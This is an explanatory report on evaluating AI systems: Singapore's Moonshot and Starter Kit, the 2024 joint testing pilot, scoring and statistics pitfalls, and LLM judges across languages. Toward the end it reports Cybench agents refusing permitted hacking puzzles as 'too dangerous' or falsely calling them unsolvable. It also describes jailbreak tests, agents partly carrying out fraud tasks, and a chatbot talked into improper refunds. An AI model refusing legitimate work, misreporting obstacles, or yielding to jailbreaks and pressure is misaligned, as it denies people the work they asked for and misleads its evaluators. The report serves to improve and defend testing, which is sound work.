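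Replacing it well requires people who know the local prejudices, and an attack module does not supply that knowledge. In late 2024, IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence organised a red-teaming exercise with partner institutes from nine Asian countries. Experts in culture and language described how stereotypes appear in their own countries, then tested models in their own languages. According to IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), cultural bias was fairly common even in everyday use, and gender bias was the most frequent kind.

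### The Starter Kit

The Starter Kit is IMDA's voluntary guide to testing applications before release. IMDA published a draft for public consultation in 2025 and version 1.0 in January 2026. The guide draws on the Global AI Assurance Pilot, in which the Foundation matched 17 organisations that use generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms.

IMDA sets out three steps: identify the risks that matter and set a passing mark, run the tests, then analyse the results. It covers five risks:

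- invented or inaccurate answers
- bias in decisions
- undesirable content
- leaks of sensitive data
- vulnerability to adversarial prompts

For each one, IMDA advises testing the application's output first and then its components. For example, an application may give a correct answer after retrieving the wrong document, and only a component test would reveal this.

Much of this advice is more useful to a beginner than the bundled tests. IMDA suggests 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one. It advises organisations to set the passing mark before testing, so that they can't move it after seeing the score, and to treat some failures as unacceptable whatever the average. For example, Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default passing mark of 95% safe responses. An application could therefore pass with 80 unsafe answers,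 but a single answer that might seriously mislead citizens would still need investigation.

The guide has at least one slip that shows why readers need some statistics of their own. IMDA writes that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts. With independent prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 10,000 is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

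Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts. A ministry that ran 10,000, saw no failures and declared the risk excluded would be badly overconfident.

Users can run the Starter Kit's tests through Moonshot, which has a guided workflow and ready-made cookbooks for running them. In January 2026, IMDA listed ten "core benchmarks", but only two were available in Moonshot. One of these checks for content that is harmful or illegal in a Western context. IMDA was still developing five benchmarks, including the equivalents for Singapore and for Southeast Asia, and planned to release them from 2026.

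Two of the five risks, bias and data leakage, had no core benchmark. IMDA explains that generic tests can't cover them because bias depends on each organisation's definition of fairness, and data leakage depends on which sensitive data the application can reach. But in its FAQ, the Foundation describes Moonshot's core benchmarks as covering all five risks. An official who read only the FAQ might select the Starter Kit cookbooks and believe the ministry had tested for bias.

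### Testing systems instead of bare models

Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), part of a series by members of the Network, sets out the broader argument behind the Starter Kit. It argues that evaluators should test systems as well as models, because systems are what people use. A system is the whole product built around a model, including its instructions, filters, documents and tools. A model on its own might invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot built on it might invent a refund policy, and an agent might pay the wrong refund.

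A model's strong benchmark score therefore doesn't show that the product works. The tutoring chatbot's model might be excellent at spotting mistakes with fractions, but the vendor's filter might block a word problem because it mentions knives, or the chatbot might look up the wrong year's syllabus. To catch such failures, the Singapore institute wants evaluators to access the system as users do, reproduce its memory and tools, and isolate the test so that it doesn't affect live services.

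Smaller governments mostly buy AI products, so they benefit from testing a product in the setting where they plan to use it. They also know more about that setting than an institute in London does.

But it makes borrowed tests less useful. The institute considers standard benchmarks a reasonable starting point but says they rarely cover enough. It also asks evaluators to do much more than run software. They need to write realistic test data, connect to unusual systems, check the automated judges, handle confidential data, find subject experts and know the relevant law. The results are also hard to compare. If ministries in two countries each write a test for their own chatbot, scores of 80% and 90% don't show which chatbot is better.

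The pilot provides some evidence for the institute's view. In the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025), participants reported rarely using off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check content safety in public-facing applications. They mostly wrote test data for each application. For example, the firm Advai tested a WhatsApp fact-checking service with 300 prompts from one public benchmark, 100 from another, and 386 that people wrote for this test. IMDA reports that the context-specific tests were essential for finding the service's particular weaknesses. The testers were specialists who could write their own tests, and some of them sell that service, so they aren't typical users. Still, if specialists found ready-made tests insufficient, a ministry that can run only those would miss many weaknesses.

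System tests don't replace model tests, however. A government that wants to know whether a new model could help criminals break into hospitals has to study the model itself, because the filters on the ministry's chatbot won't constrain criminals who use the model elsewhere.

### What ease of use gains, and what it hides

The ministry could put its test of pupils' mistakes into either tool. In Inspect, the user writes the short Python file and can change almost every step. Moonshot takes the same table of questions and answers, plus a recipe that names the dataset, the metric and the grade boundaries. Inspect is better suited to testing agents that take many steps and run code, while Moonshot makes it easier for a lawyer or a teacher to choose a test, rerun it and show a colleague the result.

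This helps an office with one programmer, who can set up the connection and leave the rest to others. Good defaults also protect beginners. Inspect lets the model under test grade itself by default, whereas the Foundation has paired a bundled safety benchmark with a separate judge model because, it says, this judge misses fewer unacceptable replies than the alternatives it considered. An inexperienced user would probably choose a worse judge.

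The drawback is that users can get a result without noticing the choices behind it. A judge that misses few bad replies may also mark many good ones as bad, and the grade doesn't show this. Moonshot users can check, since the recipes are readable text and the raw file has every answer. But they can also go from a cookbook to a grade without opening either file, while an Inspect user who writes a task must at least name a scorer. The raw file is much more useful than the report for reaching the third level of skill, interpreting results. A ministry could keep Moonshot's convenience and still build this skill by requiring someone to read the failed answers before anyone circulates a grade.

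It's also unclear how far Singapore intended Moonshot for laypeople. TechNode Global reported a promise at launch that the results would be easy to understand "even for a non-technical user", but the AI Verify Foundation's *Welcome to Moonshot's Documentation* describes a tool for AI developers and security experts. Both descriptions can be accurate if experts run the tests and others read the results, but then the readers depend on the experts to choose the right tests.

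Singapore designed both tools mainly for companies, and its advice reflects this. IMDA notes that organisations generally treat a risk as serious if bad output would damage their reputation or break the law, but it also lists other considerations, including physical safety and people's life opportunities. A government would have to put these first, because it can harm citizens without breaking the law or damaging its reputation, for instance with a chatbot that works poorly in a minority language. Local knowledge also matters. Partnership on AI's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (2026) warns that benchmarks from Western countries may miss hateful speech elsewhere, such as coded words.

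### Use outside Singapore

There is little public evidence that governments outside Singapore use either tool for their own testing. Network members have used Moonshot in joint tests, but that doesn't mean they have adopted it. The OECD's catalogue entry, *Project Moonshot*, lists no use cases. This is only weak evidence of non-use, as it is for Inspect. The OECD states that it doesn't vet or endorse the tools it lists.

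Other signs of international support don't amount to adoption. The Foundation has mapped its checklist to an international standard for managing AI and to a NIST risk framework, which helps companies avoid duplicate paperwork but doesn't show that any foreign agency has run the software. The pilot's participants came from Singapore and eight other places, but they were testing their own applications, often with other tools.

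According to UNDP's *Responsible AI*, Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, offers Litmus as a service to the country's own agencies, so a team can have its application tested before launch without first building a testing platform. A ministry in another country that installs Moonshot gets only the software and has to provide that support itself.

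## Why the same test gives different results in different hands

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes ran the same public benchmarks on the same AI model, using both Inspect and Moonshot. Their first scores differed by up to 6.5 percentage points in school mathematics and by more than 9 points on a reading test. If specialist teams can get such different results, a ministry that downloads either tool shouldn't expect the software to determine a model's correct score.

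### The pilot of November 2024

The tests were a trial run for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. According to the Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the three institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model, with input from other members. The Network recognised that the benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish between strong models, but it wanted to learn how to test jointly, not to discover anything new about Llama. Technical staff met every week and wrote down the settings they chose.

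One of the benchmarks, GSM8K, consists of grade-school word problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering, and the US and Singapore institutes used the same eight. The US institute got 96.4%, the UK 94.8% and Singapore 89.9%.

The teams then shared their code and logs, read transcripts together and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's replies in different ways, and they had set different limits on how much the model could write. After the teams debugged together, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

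The way software extracts an answer, or a limit on the length of replies, can cause a model to be marked wrong on a problem it can solve. Suppose the correct answer is 80 pencils, and the model replies, "12 boxes of 8 make 96 pencils. She gives away 16, so 80 are left, which is 10 full boxes." Software that takes the last number in the reply records 10. If the length limit cuts the reply off after the first sentence, the software records 96. Both are marked wrong, although the model can solve the problem.

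GSM8K's standard test set has 1,319 problems, so the correction cut the model's wrong answers from about 133 to about 50. More than half of its apparent mistakes therefore came from the way Singapore had set up the test.

Singapore's institute could compare its score with two others. A ministry testing alone would probably have accepted 89.9%, which is a believable score for a good model, and might have chosen another model that really scored 93% instead. Reading the transcripts of the wrong answers would have revealed the fault, but the ministry might not have thought to read them.

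It's unclear how much the choice of platform contributed. Platforms can differ in how they extract answers by default, and the Network doesn't say which institute used which platform.

### Ruling out chance

Scores also differ by luck, so it's worth checking that luck can't explain the first gap. For the UK's score, the formula for the standard error gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.948 \times 0.052}{1319}} \approx 0.006,$$

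or 0.6 percentage points. The Network printed the UK's result as 94.8 ± 0.6 and the US result as 96.4 ± 0.5, which also fits the formula. The margins are therefore probably single standard errors, and a 95% interval would be about twice as wide. Many readers would assume that "± 0.6" already meant the 95% interval.

The standard error of Singapore's first score is about 0.8 points. If the US and Singapore results were independent, the standard error of the difference between them would be

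$$\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.9 \text{ to } 1 \text{ point},$$

depending on rounding. The actual difference was 6.5 points, which is far too large for chance.

Even this calculation overstates the role of chance. The formula treats the 1,319 problems as a random sample from a larger pool, so most of the error it estimates comes from the possibility of drawing unusually easy or hard problems. But all three institutes used the same problems, so the only remaining random variation was in the model's replies. NIST similarly notes in its statistical work that the simple formula gives intervals that are too wide if the evaluator only wants to know how a model does on one fixed set of questions.

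After debugging, the UK's score was still 1.6 points below the US score, or about 21 problems. By the simple formula, that gap is roughly two standard errors, which is borderline. Since the problems were identical, some remaining difference in set-up seems more likely than luck. One possible cause is the worked examples, because the Network mentions only the US and Singapore using the same ones. The institutes could have investigated by listing the problems on which the two runs disagreed, but they published only totals.

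### Different scores without a mistake

The reading benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, consists of questions about short passages. Some have no answer in the passage, so the benchmark also tests whether a model makes up answers. For this benchmark, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much the wording affected the results.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
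|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Prescriptive | 82.7 |

The US team also spent extra time improving its prompts for this benchmark. Because it changed several things at once, the results don't show how much each change contributed.

Some of the US advantage may have little to do with reading. The score is an F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of the model's answer that is correct, with recall $R$, the share of the correct answer that the model gave:

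$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

On reading tests like this one, evaluators usually count the words that the model's answer shares with the target. If the target is "1783" and the model writes "It was signed in 1783", the answer contains the whole target, so $R = 1$, but only one of its five words matches, so $P = 0.2$ and the F1 score is 0.33. Telling the model to answer in as few words as possible would raise the score to 1 without improving its understanding of the passage.

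The mathematics gap came from a fault, and fixing it closed most of the gap. In the reading test, each score is accurate for its own prompt, and the best one to use depends on what the reader wants to know. The US result is a better guide to what the model can do with skilled help, while the UK result is probably closer to what a casual user would get. The institutes therefore discussed reporting a range of scores across prompts.

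Error bars don't show how much a score depends on the way the test was run. The UK reported a margin of ±0.4 points on SQuAD, but its score was 9.4 points below the American one. A narrow margin means a ministry has measured the score for one prompt precisely, but another reasonable prompt might give a very different score.

Only the US institute ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, which tests knowledge in fourteen languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages with less training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples in the prompt were in English for every language. The gap between English and Swahili therefore reflects both the model's weakness in Swahili and the effect of mixing two languages in the prompt, and separating the two would require rerunning the test. Network members concluded that native speakers could help make such comparisons fairer. A smaller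 government can provide this help better than a large institute can, and without much computing power.

### The settings that users have to choose

The pilot teams varied the prompt, the length limit and the extraction rule. Inspect and Moonshot leave several other choices to the user or set them by default.

Temperature controls how random the model's output is. A language model gives each possible next token a number $z_i$, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities:

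$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. If there are only two candidates and their numbers differ by 1, the model picks the favourite 73% of the time at $T = 1$ and 88% of the time at $T = 0.5$. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the favourite. This makes runs easier to repeat, but not perfectly so, because providers process many users' requests in batches, and this can slightly change the calculations.

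Many newer models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. The Network notes in its 2026 guide that more effort generally improves performance and costs more, and that the effect can be especially large in advanced mathematics. If the education ministry tests a model at high effort but the vendor runs the tutoring chatbot at low effort to save money, pupils will get a worse tutor than the one the ministry tested. More reasoning can also use up the length limit, so a limit that suited one model may cut off another's answers.

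The ministry must also decide how many times to ask each question. Suppose the chatbot gets 80% on 25 questions, and the ministry asks each one five times. The 125 replies don't necessarily give a more precise estimate of how the chatbot would do on similar questions. If it always gets the same 20 questions right and the same five wrong, the repeats add nothing, and the standard error of that estimate stays at 8 points. If it has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly every time, the repeats are as useful as new questions, and the standard error falls to 3.6 points. Most real cases are somewhere in between.

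Repeating the test also helps show whether a chatbot fails consistently or unpredictably. Teachers can plan around a chatbot that always fails on decimals, but one that fails unpredictably on a fifth of all questions is harder to use safely. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models, in which researchers gave the AI agent each task five times. The same agent often succeeded on one attempt and failed on another under identical conditions. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly.

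Repeated attempts also require a rule for combining them, and the rule can matter more than the model. If a chatbot has a 60% chance of getting a question right on each of three independent attempts, then:

- its average score is 60%
- it gets at least one attempt right 94% of the time
- it gets a majority right 65% of the time
- it gets all three right 22% of the time.

A vendor could truthfully advertise the 94%. For a pupil who asks once and believes the answer, 60% is the relevant figure.

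Finally, the same model can perform differently depending on who runs it. Llama-3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. To save memory, a provider may store them less precisely (quantisation), which can make the model worse. Providers may also limit how much text the model can take in, or configure it badly. A government that runs an open model on its own machines faces the same risks, and a tight budget gives it more reason to use a compressed version. If it uses one, it needs to say so when reporting results, because someone else's score for "Llama" may come from a better version.

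### Elicitation and held-back questions

The American work on the SQuAD prompts was an example of elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute, lists other methods. Evaluators can give the model tools, generate several answers and choose the best, or have several copies of the model criticise each other. The institute cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

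Elicitation matters most when a government wants to know whether a model could help someone do harm. A criminal may spend weeks finding a prompt that works, so an evaluator who tries one prompt and sees it fail has learned little. With a tutoring chatbot, a ministry mostly wants to know how well it works for pupils who type whatever comes to mind, and eliciting its best performance would overstate how well it works for them.

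Elicitation is also one of the harder skills to transfer through documents. The institute calls it "part science, part craft" and says current methods often don't carry over well from one model or task to another. Its checklist covers the scientific part, which includes establishing a baseline, running a small pilot, and reporting failed attempts as well as successful ones. A working group within the institute develops the more intuitive part. Staff in other governments can download the checklist, but they don't have the working group to consult.

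Reporting the best of ten prompts can inflate a score considerably. Suppose the ministry tries all ten on the same 25 questions, and the chatbot's true accuracy is 80% with each prompt. If the ten results vary independently, the best will be about 91% on average. In practice the inflation would be smaller, because results on the same questions tend to rise and fall together. But the ministry would still be picking the luckiest result, and the winning prompt would average 80% on new questions.

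The Network recommends keeping separate questions for the final score, which prevents this. Its guide also recommends an exploratory set of two to five further questions for getting to know the model. Evaluators shouldn't look at the final questions until they have finished tuning. The pilot report mentions a "development set", which suggests that the US team tuned its SQuAD prompts on separate questions, but the report doesn't describe the split.

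Holding questions back makes the final score of a small test less precise, since a score based on 25 questions has twice the standard error of one based on 100. If the ministry has only 100 questions, it may do better to settle on a sensible prompt in advance and use nearly all of them for the final score. The decision is even easier if it is testing a finished chatbot, because the vendor has already written the instructions. The ministry then needs only a few spare questions to check the connection and refine the scoring rule.

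### The Network's guide of July 2026

The Network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. The guide is for third-party evaluators (organisations that test models they didn't build) and covers the work from choosing an objective to debugging a run.

Much of the Network's advice would have helped in the 2024 pilot. It says that evaluators who compare models should always score the outputs in the same way, but may vary the prompts to get each model's best performance. By this standard, the different extraction rules in the mathematics test were a fault, while the different prompts in the reading test were legitimate. The Network also asks evaluators to keep full logs, including those of any LLM judge, and to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and every relevant setting. With these records, another institute can find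 the cause of a discrepancy without weeks of meetings.

The pilot teams had suggested agreeing on methods before testing, and the 2026 guide calls this best practice. The guide describes the process, known as preregistration, as reviewing and approving the experiments and a draft report before starting work on the model. A ministry could do this with a two-page document at almost no cost.

The exploratory set is too small to reliably detect a badly configured model. The guide suggests using it to check that results are broadly consistent with published scores, but it has only two to five questions. If a fault lowered a model's accuracy from 96% to 90%, roughly the drop Singapore saw, the model would still get all five questions right 59% of the time. With about 100 questions, an evaluator would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. So the comparison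 should be made on the tuning set, if that is large enough.

The guide covers only existing automated tests of models. It doesn't explain how to build evaluations or interpret results, and it leaves out agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of whether AI makes people better at a task. The Network suggests that evaluators combine automated tests with these other methods, and it plans to work on agents next.

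The guide acknowledges what may be the most important gap for smaller governments. It says that evaluators with few resources may have to prioritise, but leaves open which items should come first and whether cheaper versions of tests count as good practice. A ministry with one programmer can't repeat every question, validate the judge, compare providers and read hundreds of transcripts. The pilot suggests starting with the transcripts of wrong answers, since reading twenty takes little time and would probably reveal a fault like Singapore's.

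### How the US guidance compares

The Network's guide draws heavily on NIST AI 800-2, a US document, and often refers readers to it for more detail. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the document as a draft for public comment on 30 January 2026. The draft has three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's guide largely follows the first two and has no equivalent of the third.

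A ministry that reads only the international guide therefore misses some of the advice it most needs. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI* (Smith, 2026), the draft asks evaluators to report their uncertainty and avoid claims beyond what the benchmark covers. It also says that automated benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, stable and easy to verify, and less well when tasks are subjective or involve people. Tutoring is closer to the second kind, so a ministry could follow all the advice on running a test and still learn little about how well the chatbot tutors.

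The draft also encourages evaluators to publish results for individual questions alongside averages and, as an emerging practice, to release transcripts. With question-level results from the pilot, anyone could have investigated the remaining 1.6-point gap between the US and UK. The draft warns that a statistical analysis may not account for the effects of prompt format. The narrow error bars on SQuAD have this problem.

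The Princeton University researchers support the draft's structure but think it overemphasizes accuracy. They want it to require repeated runs rather than let evaluators weigh them against cost. They also argue that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. Their objection is reasonable for agents that issue refunds or change records. But five runs cost about five times as much as one, and a ministry that only wants an average score for a written test would usually learn more by spending the money on new questions.

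The two documents don't provide fully independent support for the same advice. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the members' preliminary consensus reflects many of the US centre's efforts, including the draft. The advice is mostly sound, but a smaller government that adopts the international guide also adopts a good deal of American thinking about what to measure and how.

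Other US drafts address some of what the Network left out. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes NIST AI 200-2, which sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build assessments around their own objectives. In November 2026, NIST also requested comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), its guidance for measuring "uplift", the difference that AI makes to what people can do. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", now the US administration's term for AI. The education ministry ultimately wants to know whether pupils learn more with the chatbot. To find out, it would have to compare pupils who use the chatbot with pupils who don't, which neither Inspect nor Moonshot can do.

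## Scoring answers and judging what a result means

The mathematics problems in the 2024 pilot each had one right answer, so the institutes only had to agree on how to find it in a reply. Most safety tests have no answer key. If a pupil asks the tutoring chatbot how to find out where a classmate lives, both acceptable and unacceptable replies could take many forms, so someone has to read each reply and decide whether it is acceptable. When there are thousands, testers usually use an LLM judge.

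### How to check a judge

An LLM judge receives the question, the reply and the scoring criteria, and returns a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". To check these labels, people who know the language and the subject label a random sample of the same replies, ideally without seeing the judge's labels. The tester then compares the two sets.

The obvious measure is the percentage of replies on which they agree, but this can mislead. If 95% of the replies are safe, a judge that passes everything will agree with people 95% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa,

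$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each side uses each label. For the judge that passes everything, both are 0.95, so $\kappa = 0$. Perfect agreement gives 1.

Percentage agreement can be much higher than agreement corrected for chance. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges assess the same replies in English and five other languages. On advice in fields such as finance, one judge gave matching safety verdicts across languages 98.7% of the time, but its agreement corrected for chance, measured with a close relative of kappa, was only 0.09. It gave nearly every reply the same label, so the high percentage doesn't show that it could tell safe advice from unsafe advice. The judges were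 generally more reliable on violence and other overt harms, so a ministry would find it harder to use them to test whether a chatbot gives pupils sensible advice.

### What the second and third joint exercises found

The Network's second and third joint testing exercises, in February and July 2025, compared judges with human annotators in many languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, in which the models Mistral Large and Gemma 2 answered prompts about privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime. Other prompts were jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safeguards. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which tested agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The agents had simulated tools, which imitated actions such as sending money without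 performing them.

| | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Items per language | Up to 699 prompts | 156 tasks |
| Average pass rates of the two models | 85% and 74% | 46% and 23% |
| Judges | 1 | 2 |
| Disagreement between judge and people | Up to 18.9% | 15–36% and 23–41% |

The pass rates come from the human labels. They suggest that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots, although the two exercises used different models and different risks. In the second exercise, safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In the third, only one of the two models did better in English.

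The judge in the second exercise disagreed with human annotators on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages. The rate was 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese, and between 6.7% and 8.9% in Korean, French and Farsi. The most common cause was a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one example, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test requires and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted the reply because it was factual and included a warning, while the human annotator rejected it because the detail helped the user carry out the test.

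Some of the disagreement may come from the annotators. Most languages had only a few annotators, and some of them changed their minds when shown the same prompt again. A strict annotator would make a judge look worse than it is, which might partly explain why Japanese, a language with plenty of training data, had the highest rate.

Agents were harder to judge. In one task, the judges classified the user's request to move money from stolen accounts as harmless. In others, the agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. People counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some judges passed it. The judges were usually more lenient than people, though both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese.

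The agents passed about 35% of the tasks overall, so a rule that failed every task would have disagreed with people about 35% of the time. In their worst languages, the two judges did about as badly. Part of the increase in disagreement since the second exercise may be due to a better method. After feedback on the earlier exercise, the organisers kept the judges' verdicts out of the main annotation sheet so that they wouldn't influence people. The second exercise's disagreement figures may therefore be too low.

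Swahili was among the four languages with 5% disagreement or less in the second exercise. In the third, disagreement was highest for Swahili, Telugu and Hindi in most risk categories. A ministry that had checked its judge on Swahili chat replies would have had little idea how well the judge would score agents working in Swahili.

### Newer evidence on judges across languages

Most judges in these exercises and in later studies are now old or were small to begin with, so better models may have solved the problem. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) used Gemma 4, released in 2026, as its main judge, and native speakers reviewed 320 of the judge's verdicts in each of five Indian languages. Kappa was between 0.85 and 0.91 in four of the languages but only 0.56 in Telugu. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements in Telugu, so the low kappa may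 reflect a few hard cases rather than the judge's Telugu in general.

A second judge, GPT-6 Luna, agreed closely with the first in every language, with a kappa of at least 0.86. A tester who compared only the two judges, without a native speaker's check, would have missed the problem with Telugu, because two models can make the same mistake.

*IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports encouraging agreement between a judge and native speakers in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, with a kappa of 0.81 to 0.84 when the judge only had to separate safe replies from unsafe ones. On a finer scale, kappa for Hindi fell to 0.70. *IndicSafe* (2026) found a lower kappa, about 0.64, for GPT-4o with four labels. Using simple questions and choosing the judge carefully probably both help.

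The evidence for African languages is thinner and less encouraging. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), a judge labelled more Igbo and Swahili replies as harmful after they were translated into English. Either the judge missed harm in the originals or the translation added some. *BabelJudge* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a model small enough for a ministry to run on its own machine. When the model compared two Swahili replies, its choice depended more on their order than on their quality.

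The language of the judge's instructions can also change the score. In *Multilingual Prompt Localization for Agent-as-a-Judge*, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) used GPT-4o to judge whether pieces of software met their requirements. It marked 42.8% of requirements as met when everything was in Hindi, but 23.2% when the instructions were in English and the software and Hindi requirements stayed the same. The equivalent change in Arabic made almost no difference. Nobody compared these verdicts with human ones, so it's unclear which Hindi figure is closer to the truth. Still, if a ministry translates its test questions but leaves the judge's prompt in English, that can nearly halve the score.

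Few researchers check for such effects. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found 650 papers in computational linguistics that mention LLM judges, of which only 33 use them in multilingual or low-resource settings. Many of those rely on a single judge.

### Correcting a judge's errors

If the ministry knows how often its judge is wrong, it can correct the score. Suppose that 60% of the chatbot's replies are safe, and that the judge passes 95% of the safe replies and 30% of the unsafe ones. It will report

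$$0.60 \times 0.95 + 0.40 \times 0.30 = 0.69,$$

or 69%. This isn't an unusually bad judge. It disagrees with people on 15% of replies, the same as in Telugu in the second exercise, and its kappa is about 0.68.

Let $p$ be the share of replies the judge passes, $s$ the share of safe replies it passes, and $f$ the share of unsafe replies it passes. Then $p = \theta s + (1-\theta)f$, where $\theta$ is the true share of safe replies. Solving for $\theta$ gives

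$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.69 - 0.30}{0.95 - 0.30} = 0.60.$$

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

The same judge also makes chatbots look more alike. A chatbot with 95% safe replies would score about 92%, so a true gap of 35 points between the two chatbots would appear as only 23.

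The correction depends on $s$ and $f$, which the ministry can only learn from replies that people have labelled. If it instead takes them from a published English test in which the judge passed 10% of unsafe replies, the formula gives $(0.69 - 0.10)/(0.95 - 0.10)$, which is still 69%, so the correction removes none of the error.

So it needs local labels, and the next question is how many. Say the judge scores 500 replies, and native speakers label another 100, chosen at random. They find 60 safe and 40 unsafe, and the judge passes 57 of the safe ones and 12 of the unsafe ones. The variance formula from Lee and colleagues gives a 95% interval of about 60% ± 12 points for the corrected score. The judge's raw score of 69% would have had a margin of only ± 4 points, but that interval excludes the right answer.

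However, the 100 human labels alone give 60% ± 10, so with a judge this weak, the formula's estimate is less precise than one that ignores the judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compares the formula with PPI++, which starts from the human average and uses the judge's scores only to refine it. By my calculation, applying PPI++ to the 500 automated verdicts here would reduce the margin modestly, from 10 points to between 7 and 8.

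The older formula is more attractive when the ministry can reuse $s$ and $f$, for instance to check each update of the chatbot without labelling more replies. But Fiedler shows this is risky, because a judge's error rates can depend on which model's replies it scores. On a set of biology questions, $s - f$ for one judge was 0.09 with one model's answers and 0.38 with another's. Dividing by a number as small as 0.09 magnifies every error, and sharing error rates between two models sometimes produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler compared models, not languages, but there's little reason to expect error rates to transfer better between languages.

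All of this treats the human labels as the truth. If two native speakers disagree about what is safe, no formula will settle it.

### When the test measures something else

A ministry could correct its judge perfectly and still misread the score, because the test may have low construct validity. In the third exercise, some tasks gave the agent a harmless but incomplete request, and the safe response was to ask for clarification. The scoring rules failed agents that did something harmful, but also agents that couldn't use their tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The "safety" pass rate therefore partly measured competence, and a more capable model could score higher without being any more careful.

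A chatbot's reply in garbled Telugu contains no usable instructions for a crime, so a simple scoring rule may count it as safe. Annotators in the second exercise encountered such replies and added a "not applicable" label for them.

Faulty items cause the same kind of problem, and even well-known tests can contain them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles customer service for an airline. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They had LLM judges read the transcripts, then checked each case by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 were faulty. In nine of these, the official answer contradicted the airline policy the agent had to follow. The rest had ambiguous instructions, or errors in the database or grading.

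The score was the share of tasks an agent solved in all five attempts. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies that agents passed the faulty half less than 2% of the time, so the faulty tasks had cut the average to about half its real value.

Models with similar scores can also differ in ways that matter to a buyer. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo did about equally well on τ-Bench, but customers could talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy roughly four times as often, for example by giving an improper refund. A tutoring chatbot will face the same pressure from pupils who want it to do their homework.

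### Refusals, broken tasks and shortcuts

In a test of ability, a refusal usually counts as a failure, so a model that refuses a task looks unable to do it. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK institute, CAISI and several other organisations, gives an example. The researchers ran Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and got unexpectedly low scores. When they read some of the low-scoring transcripts, they found that the agent sometimes called a step "too dangerous" or stopped halfway.

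The team first searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". This found a few cases but missed others, because models phrase refusals in many ways. They then wrote an Inspect Scout scanner that sorts transcripts into four categories:

- no refusal
- a partial refusal, after which the agent makes real progress
- an indirect refusal, in which the agent avoids the task without saying so
- a critical refusal, in which it never tries.

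The scanner chose the right category for 99% of 400 transcripts that a researcher had labelled. During this check, the team also found agents that declared a puzzle unsolvable and quit, so it widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include this behaviour. Once refusals are marked, testers can rerun those puzzles with a different prompt or report refusals separately from failed attempts.

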